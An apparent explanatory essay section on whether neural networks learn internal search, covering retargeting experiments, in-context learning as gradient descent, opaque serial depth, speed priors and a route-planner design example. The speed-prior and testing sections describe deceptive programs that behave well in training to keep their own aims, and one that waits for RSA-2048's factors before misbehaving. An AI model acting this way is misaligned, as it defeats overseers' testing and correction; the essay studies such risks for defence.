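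Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, wanted to exclude direct calculation from "search" for a different reason. Sourbut reserves the term for algorithms that propose an option and then weigh it. Someone who fits a line to data by inverting a matrix may recall the method, judge that it will work and apply it. The inversion is only a heuristic, but the person has deliberated, because they could have decided that the matrix was too big and tried something else. By this standard, a route-finder that always reads hub labels does not search, but one that first checks whether the roads have changed, and switches to Dijkstra's algorithm if they have, searches in a small way.

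A good part of the disagreement about selection comes from differing definitions. Vendrov argues that a program with a fixed budget cannot compare many candidates, but such a program could still solve many kinds of problem by considering only a few candidates for each. Vendrov describes human problem-solving this way and calls it "not very search-like", although people are the standard example of general problem solvers. Vendrov also thought that Hubinger's reduction used the word in something closer to Wentworth's sense. When another participant suggested that their dispute came down to definitions, Vendrov replied that it probably did, and added that the narrower sense also covers programs that behave as if they were running through solutions, especially in situations unlike their training.

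Vendrov and Wentworth still disagree about whether gradient descent tends to produce one compact general procedure rather than many specialised ones. Wentworth's definition highlights a risk for designers, which is that a program that accepts many goals may pursue one that nobody tested. This risk is separate from the program's improvement on faster hardware.

### Strong heuristics with a small search on top

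The first reply to Vendrov's post asked why a network had to be either pure search or no search. The commenter expected training to produce many heuristics about what usually works, along with a much more efficient search that uses them. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum, with depth-first search near one end and a thermostat near the other, and expected gradient descent to select something closer to the thermostat. Vendrov would not call a network very search-like if it ran five steps of gradient descent over a billion numbers before acting, because the result would depend mostly on whatever set up the starting point and the error signal.

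*Searching for Search*, a 2022 post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes measuring that division of work by how many bits of optimization come from each part of a program. Suppose a program's heuristics are so good that each plan they produce matches the best of 2^36 (about 69 billion) random plans. If the program compares 16 of these plans and keeps the best, the heuristics supply 36 bits and the comparison supplies four.

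| | Heuristics apply | Heuristics do not apply |
|---|---|---|
| 16 comparisons | 40 bits | 4 bits |
| 64 comparisons, on a machine four times faster | 42 bits | 6 bits |

On a problem where the heuristics don't help, the program has only the few bits of information it gets from comparing plans. It would need 69 billion times as many comparisons to make up for the missing heuristics. A program of this kind improves slightly with more computation on its own task and is nearly useless on others, even if the part that compares plans would work on any task.

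Human experts show something similar. *Searching for Search* cites experiments in which chess masters remembered positions from real games better than novices did, because they saw familiar groups of pieces as single units. The advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The masters had compressed the space of positions in a way that suited real games.

The intermediate view is therefore mildly reassuring about generality only if the heuristics are fixed. A program that could derive new heuristics at run time, as Wentworth's argument from relaxation proposes, would keep much of its ability on unfamiliar problems. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Nathan Helm-Burger suggested testing whether an agent generates new heuristics for new tasks or keeps reusing a few old ones. Neither the Sokoban nor the chess experiments found a network that generated new heuristics for new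 tasks.

*Searching for Searching for Search*, a reply from 2024, doubts that the two ends of the continuum can be told apart inside a network. One could describe a thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down", and a network with a limited number of steps can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics. The post defines search broadly enough to cover every kind, then calls the definition useless because it gives researchers nothing specific to look for. The post recommends looking for smaller steps instead, such as evaluating, eliminating or merging options.

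The Sokoban network has some parts of a search procedure, since it eliminates routes that hit walls and compares routes that cross. But these parts are specific to Sokoban, because the weights that extend a route encode that game's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying these weights by 1.4, so its method extends to new layouts and, with this adjustment, to larger boards. A version of Sokoban in which the player could pull boxes would presumably need different weights.

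### Changing the goal inside a network

A general search must take its goal as an input. A*, for example, takes its destination as a pair of coordinates, and changing them produces a route to somewhere else. Wentworth's argument about smaller problems is some reason to expect the same design even in a network trained for a single goal.

This suggests a test, known as *retargeting*:

1. Find the activity that represents the goal.
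2. Change that activity to represent a different goal, leaving the weights and the input alone.
3. See whether the network now plans for the new goal, and repeat this for many goals.

If a researcher can give a network new goals by changing its internal activity, and the network pursues any of them efficiently, it has machinery that takes goals as input. If it responds only to some goals, part of the goal is probably built into the weights. No response at all is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have changed the wrong activity or there may be no single goal to change. *Searching for Searching for Search* points out that many possible search procedures have no consistent overall objective. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which proposed retargeting as a way to align AI systems, lists the lack of a retargetable search as one way the idea could fail.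 One commenter thought the systems that matter would probably not have one.

The clearest experiments come from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network with 15 convolutional layers that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, it reached the cheese 71% of the time.

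Halfway through the network, 128 channels each hold a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's position. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes separated. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

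They then tried retargeting by setting a single number in one channel to a large positive value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited number. To measure how well this worked, the researchers took the probabilities that the network gave to each correct move on the direct path to the target and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

which is a kind of average probability per move. In 13-by-13 mazes it came to 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are less impressive than they look. At 0.647 per move, the agent would complete a ten-move path without a single deviation only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour.

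Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found. The edits worked less well when the target was far from the path to the top-right corner. Training had evidently given the network a preference for that corner, which competed with the cheese signal. The researchers could strengthen this preference by adding a list of numbers to the network's activity, but subtracting the same list did not weaken it.

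The maze network therefore accepts a location as a goal, within limits. This is more general than a memorised route, but it is not evidence of search. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one path between any two squares and no alternatives to compare. The network was also more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. There is no obvious reason why a program that calculated path length would do this.

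The Sokoban steering experiments in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* could not show a similar result, because they changed the network's planned route but not its goal. Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mostly represent the positions of targets, and editing those would be a natural way to try changing the goal.

### An optimization procedure learned from prediction

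Sokoban and the maze each have one kind of goal. In-context learning looks like a better candidate for a general procedure, since the examples in the input can set a new task each time. The best-known evidence that in-context learning can involve optimization comes from *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023).

Small transformers were trained to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item was a list of numbers, and a hidden matrix W turned each item into the next, with some random noise added. Every sequence had a new W, so memorising rules could not help, and the network had to estimate W from the items it had seen.

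One way to do this is to choose a matrix Φ that makes the following error small:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_(i+1) − Φ s_i‖²

where s_i is the i-th item and the sum covers every pair of neighbours so far. For example, suppose the items are single numbers, the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and the hidden rule is "double it". If gradient descent starts from Φ = 0 and reduces L with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives Φ = 1 and predicts 4 as the next item. The second gives 1.5 and predicts 6, and the third gives 1.75 and predicts 7. The right answer is 8.

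Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in ordinary transformers, can carry out one step of gradient descent. The one-layer network they trained learned almost exactly this calculation. Deeper networks learned a faster method, in which the layers also transform the data so that each step achieves more. The prediction errors of standard transformers with three and seven layers closely matched those of three and seven steps of this method. The fixed number of layers thus limits how much optimization the network can do for each prediction.

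Von Oswald and colleagues call this procedure a mesa-optimizer. Whether it counts as search again depends on the definition. Seven steps would hardly qualify under Vendrov's definition. The procedure also works by approximating a matrix inverse, which is very close to the case Sourbut wanted to exclude. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that the network optimizes but object that fitting a line to data is not agentic behaviour.

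The researchers also tested whether the procedure was tied to its original task. Without retraining the seven-layer network, they gave it a series of questions and answers, followed by a final question. A hidden matrix turned each question into its answer. The network's error fell as it saw more examples, and it could learn a second matrix after the first. But it had learned to pair every item with the next, which suits a continuous sequence. When the examples are separate, it also pairs each answer with the next, unrelated question, so ten examples produce ten real pairs and nine false ones. Training a single separator token to go between the examples, with the rest of the network unchanged, improved the results considerably.

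### How far learning from context extends

These networks were small and their data was artificial. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) looked for the same behaviour in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They found that learning from examples in the prompt and training on those examples by gradient descent changed the model's outputs differently, and that the two methods differed in how much the order of the examples mattered. They concluded that the equivalence of the two methods was still an open hypothesis. They also objected that earlier studies had trained networks specifically to learn from context. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided this by training only on prediction, but they did not show that the result holds for natural language.

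Later theory has narrowed but not closed the gap between what a transformer could do and what training makes it do. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that most proofs in this area build suitable weights by hand, which does not show that training would find them. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) considers a case nearer to the designer's concern, where the network uses its context to improve how it acts. Its proof that training converges covers only linear attention with weights that start close to the best solution.

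*Context Collapse* (2026) contrasts the view that transformers imitate gradient descent with a rival view, that they infer which hidden task produced the examples. The two views can give the same predictions on familiar tasks, but their predictions may differ on an unfamiliar one. A network that fits a rule to the examples might still succeed there, while one that only recognises tasks from training would not recognise the task. Many studies don't test unfamiliar tasks. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), for instance, predicts quite precisely how a network's errors fall as it sees more context, but only for data like its training data.

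*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) tested generalisation at three levels. The transformers generalised within a task and between tasks of the same type, but not to types of problem that were missing from their training. With suitable training data, they could handle new combinations of familiar basis functions, which are simple functions that add up to more complicated ones. Similarly, the Sokoban network can solve new layouts made from familiar kinds of squares and moves.

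Learning from context is still the more general of the two procedures. The network that von Oswald and colleagues trained can fit hidden matrices that were not in its training data, even in a question-and-answer format it was not trained on. But it takes only data as input, and its objective, a small squared error, is built into the weights. A user can therefore give the network a new rule to learn but cannot give it a task other than prediction. Under Wentworth's definition, the procedure must also accept new goals. Current language models accept many kinds of written goals, but the experiments on small transformers do not establish whether language models do so with one internal procedure or with many specialised ones.

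## What a designer can do to keep search out or keep it bounded

The small networks that researchers have examined learned procedures suited to their own tasks, but some compared alternatives, and some improved with extra rounds of computation. A designer who wants to avoid both behaviors can change the task, the network's design or how training chooses among programs, then test the result. These measures suit a program with one job better than a general assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes planning at run time as "very likely to arise as capabilities increase".

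### Narrow tasks

Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting each system to a narrow task, as in Drexler's proposal for separate AI services. In their model, search adds little when there are few kinds of situation. For example, simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a system trained on it doesn't need search. However, developers must then build many systems, and a request that falls between two of them may get no good answer.

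A task can be narrow in subject and still present a huge number of situations. Sokoban is a single game, yet a network learned to plan in it. In a town with 150 roads, there are 551,300 ways to close three. A more useful test of narrowness is whether stored answers or a known rule can cover every case the program will encounter.

Tasks that involve people are harder to keep narrow. A system that predicts people's choices may learn machinery for comparing options and then reuse it for its own decisions. Hubinger and colleagues note that this can happen even when the task isn't to predict people, because a model of human behaviour helps predict any data that humans produced. That includes nearly all the text that language models learn from.

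The designer can also restrict the training examples. For example, training a small transformer on random graphs left it bad at long searches. Such a restriction keeps the search short by leaving the program unable to solve hard cases, so it is acceptable only if something else recognises and handles those cases.

### Less memory between decisions

A program that saves its intermediate results can spread one computation over several decisions. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to favour internal search, because the program has less need to finish before each output. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied spread its computation this way, walking in circles to gain more rounds of computation.

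Clearing the memory after every decision limits a search to one decision's computation but does not prevent it. The comparison network without memory still formed a plan within each decision. It did almost as well on ordinary levels but much worse on medium ones, where planning matters more.

A designer can estimate that limit before training. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define *opaque serial depth* as the longest chain of simple operations that a program can carry out without producing an intermediate result that people can read. Operations done side by side count once. Adding eight numbers, for instance, takes three steps, because the program can add them in pairs. They worked out how the depth grows in several designs with L layers, T tokens and D numbers per token:

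| Design | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent layers | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states for C steps | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Model with unreadable memory that lasts between requests | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The calculated upper bound for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, is 11,662 steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter rule for what counts as readable. The output must consist of tokens whose meanings the model first learned from material people can understand, and developers must not have retrained the model to use those tokens as a code for something else. Under this rule, Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. Repeating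 a network's layers multiplies its depth by the number of repetitions.

Low depth rules out long chains of reasoning, but a shallow network can still compare many short plans in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do cite a reason to think the limit affects planning, which is that low-depth circuits cannot solve some standard planning problems if widely believed conjectures hold. The measure also partly assumes that text is readable. Sheffield and colleagues count written reasoning as readable even if later training garbles it, because they want a figure that developers can determine in advance.

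### Search supplied from outside

The designer can write the search in ordinary code and train a network only to score the options. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the stronger this hand-written search is, the less a search learned inside the network would add. For example, a route-finder could use a network to estimate the travel time on each road and leave the choice of route to Dijkstra's algorithm. The designer can then see in the code how many options the program compares, and cap that number.

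A network that trains on the results of a supplied search can still learn look-ahead, as Leela's did. To avoid this, a designer could train the network on measured travel times instead of finished routes. The outer search also tends to find options that the network scores too highly, because it looks for the highest score, and a longer search may find more of them.

### Preferring fast programs

Training could also favour programs that compute less, a preference that writers on AI safety call a *speed prior*. Most of them hope it will exclude one dangerous kind of search, in which a program with its own aims behaves well during training so that training will not change those aims.

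*The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive* compares two programs that both search. The honest one stores a description of roughly what the designer wants. The deceptive one stores a simpler aim, so in every run it has to work out that it should please the designer for now, and then how to do so. This makes the deceptive program shorter but slower. Suppose the honest program needs 50 more bits of storage and the deceptive one needs 1,000 more operations. Training then favours the honest program if it penalises 20 operations more than one bit.

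The post proposes that the designer start training with very few rounds of computation, add a few more only if performance is poor, and stop at the first number that works. The honest program should reach good performance first, since it needs less time. According to a review of this work, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, the method would probably take too much computation, and each increase would have to be small enough that the honest and deceptive programs did not become possible at the same time. The method also fails if memory lasts from one run to the next, because the deceptive program can then work out its strategy once and remember it.

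One commenter on the post objected that it treats search as a separate part that can be given any aim, and doubted that gradient descent builds such a part. The post's author replied that the argument does not need a clean separation. Another commenter suggested having the network give a probability of stopping at each round and weighting each round's output accordingly, so that gradient descent could adjust the thinking time. The author worried that later rounds could produce larger outputs to cancel the weighting.

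The review describes Paul Colognese's argument that a preference for speed is safer when based on average running time than on the maximum. If the hardest request takes 1,000 operations, a program judged on its maximum can use 900 extra operations on a request that needs 100 without penalty. Judging it on the average would penalize those extra operations. However, a strong preference for speed also rewards shortcuts and stored answers, which may fail on new cases.

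"Fastest" also has no meaning until the machine is specified. The review's example is checking that a string consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. On a simple theoretical computer with one tape of memory, the best method takes time proportional to N log N for a string of length N, while a second tape reduces this to N. Bounded optimality avoids this ambiguity because it is defined for a specific machine, but the fastest program on that machine may not be the fastest on its replacement.

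### Forwarding the guarantee

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* points out that even if training selects a fast program, and that program works by finding another program for each new task, the second program need not be fast. The paper calls this difficulty "forwarding the guarantee".

For example, suppose a program tries 1,000 candidate rules, uses 110 operations to produce and test each one, and then runs the winner once for 100 operations, for a total of 110,100. A winner that ran in half the time would save 50 operations, fewer than the 110 needed to try one more candidate. The fastest search therefore stops at the first rule that is good enough, and that rule may lack whatever made the outer program safe.

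The review covers several attempts to solve this. One allows only tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate sends its output to one other gate. Circuits for different tasks then cannot share parts, so the smallest circuit for all the tasks should contain the smallest circuit for each. But such a circuit has to recompute an intermediate result every time it is used, and the review describes the restriction as too severe for interesting problems. Another attempt gives the model a separate output that signals when it is proposing a program instead of an answer, which would let the designer time the final program directly. This approach assumes that tasks divide neatly into smaller ones.

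The review's own proposal is to penalise only the last program in the chain. The penalty depends on

μ(M) − μ(M′)

where μ is running time, M is the model, and M′ is a copy retrained to stop just before the last program starts. In the example, this is 110,100 − 110,000 = 100, so a winner twice as fast would halve the penalised time. To find the stopping point, the designer would retrain copies under different time limits and watch for the output to change. Every update of the main model could require several of these extra training runs, which the review concedes is not competitive. A deceptive program might also fake the stopping point.

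Speed priors may be unable to rule out deceptive programs completely. The review notes that if training could reliably find the smallest circuit for any task in a reasonable time, then under one conjecture private-key cryptography could not exist. This argument doesn't apply to training that finds merely small circuits, but their extra size might leave room for a deceptive program. Even a speed prior that eliminated deceptive search would leave honest search in place, so speed priors address the purpose of a search more than whether it happens.

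### Testing the selected program

Running the program with more computation than intended can reveal a search that the budget had cut short, if the problems are hard enough to need the extra computation. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, thinking steps revealed such a search on medium and hard levels.

If nothing improves, there are several possible reasons besides the absence of search:

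- The sample may be too small. On 100 levels, a gain of five percentage points is only five levels, which could be chance.
- The test may use the wrong amount. The Sokoban network's success rate peaked and then fell, so a single test with a very large budget could miss the gain.
- The program may need a different change. Extra time never got the Sokoban network through the widest mazes, but multiplying some of its weights did.
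- A larger program may call this one repeatedly, as Leela's tree search does, and gain from faster hardware even though the network itself does not.

A deceptive program could also behave well throughout the tests. The post on speed and simplicity describes one that waits to misbehave until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a tester could not factor. According to the post, training pressure alone is unlikely to produce such a program, because the check adds length and running time.

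Looking inside the program can miss search for different reasons. A probe finds only the concept that researchers trained it to find. Taufeeque and colleagues at first missed the competition between routes in their network, and found it only when they traced the weights. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so researchers have no complete list of things to look for. The inputs also matter. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in hard puzzles, and might have missed much of it if they had inspected easy positions instead.

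A designer needs both tests because either one alone can mislead. Leela's network looks ahead but does not gain from a second run, while the maze networks gained from extra rounds, apparently without comparing routes.

### Choosing a route planner for one device

Suppose a courier firm wants a route planner for a handheld device with one gigabyte of memory. The town has 100 junctions and 150 roads, and the council announces road closures each morning.

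A table can store the next junction for every start and destination, at one byte per entry. The map with no closures needs 9,900 bytes. The 11,326 possible maps with at most two closures take about 112 megabytes. Adding every map with three closures raises the total to 5.6 gigabytes, which does not fit.

The alternatives are two transformers that receive the day's map as input. One has 12 separate layers. The other is recurrent and runs a block of four layers three times, so it does the same computation per answer with about a third of the weights. The accuracies below are invented for illustration. The depths come from the approximate formula that Sheffield and colleagues give for a standard transformer:

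depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers run, d is the network's width (256), and S is the number of input items (100 junctions). With these values and each logarithm rounded up, each layer adds 56 steps.

| | Stored routes | Fixed-layer network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct routes, up to two closures | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Correct routes, five closures | No answer | 88% | 87% |
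| The same with four times the rounds | No answer | 88% | 95% |
| Opaque serial depth as designed | One lookup | 672 | 672 |
| Depth with four times the rounds | One lookup | 672 | 2,688 |
| How to check it | Recompute every entry | Test samples and look inside | The same, at many numbers of rounds |

With up to two closures, the table is the best choice. It is exact, faster hardware cannot change its answers, and the designer can check all of it. Running Dijkstra's algorithm once for each destination on each map would take about half a minute at the speed Bast and colleagues measured.

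For days with more closures, the firm can add Dijkstra's algorithm to the device, where it would take roughly 24 microseconds for 100 junctions at that speed. The device would then run a search, but the designer would have written it, and it would accept only a map and two junctions and stop once it had the exact answer. The firm has no reason to train a network for this job.

A network becomes worthwhile if travel times have to be estimated from something nobody can write a rule for, such as photographs of the roads. The firm could then train it to estimate the time for each road and keep Dijkstra's algorithm to choose the route. If the network also has to choose the route, the fixed-layer version is the better choice. The two networks are about equally accurate on the present device, and the recurrent one is more accurate only when it gets extra rounds, which the designer wanted to rule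 out.

The recurrent network would make sense on a device too small to hold 12 separate layers. The designer should then fix the number of rounds at three with a step counter instead of a clock, clear the network's memory after each request, and test it well beyond three rounds before anyone installs it on faster hardware.
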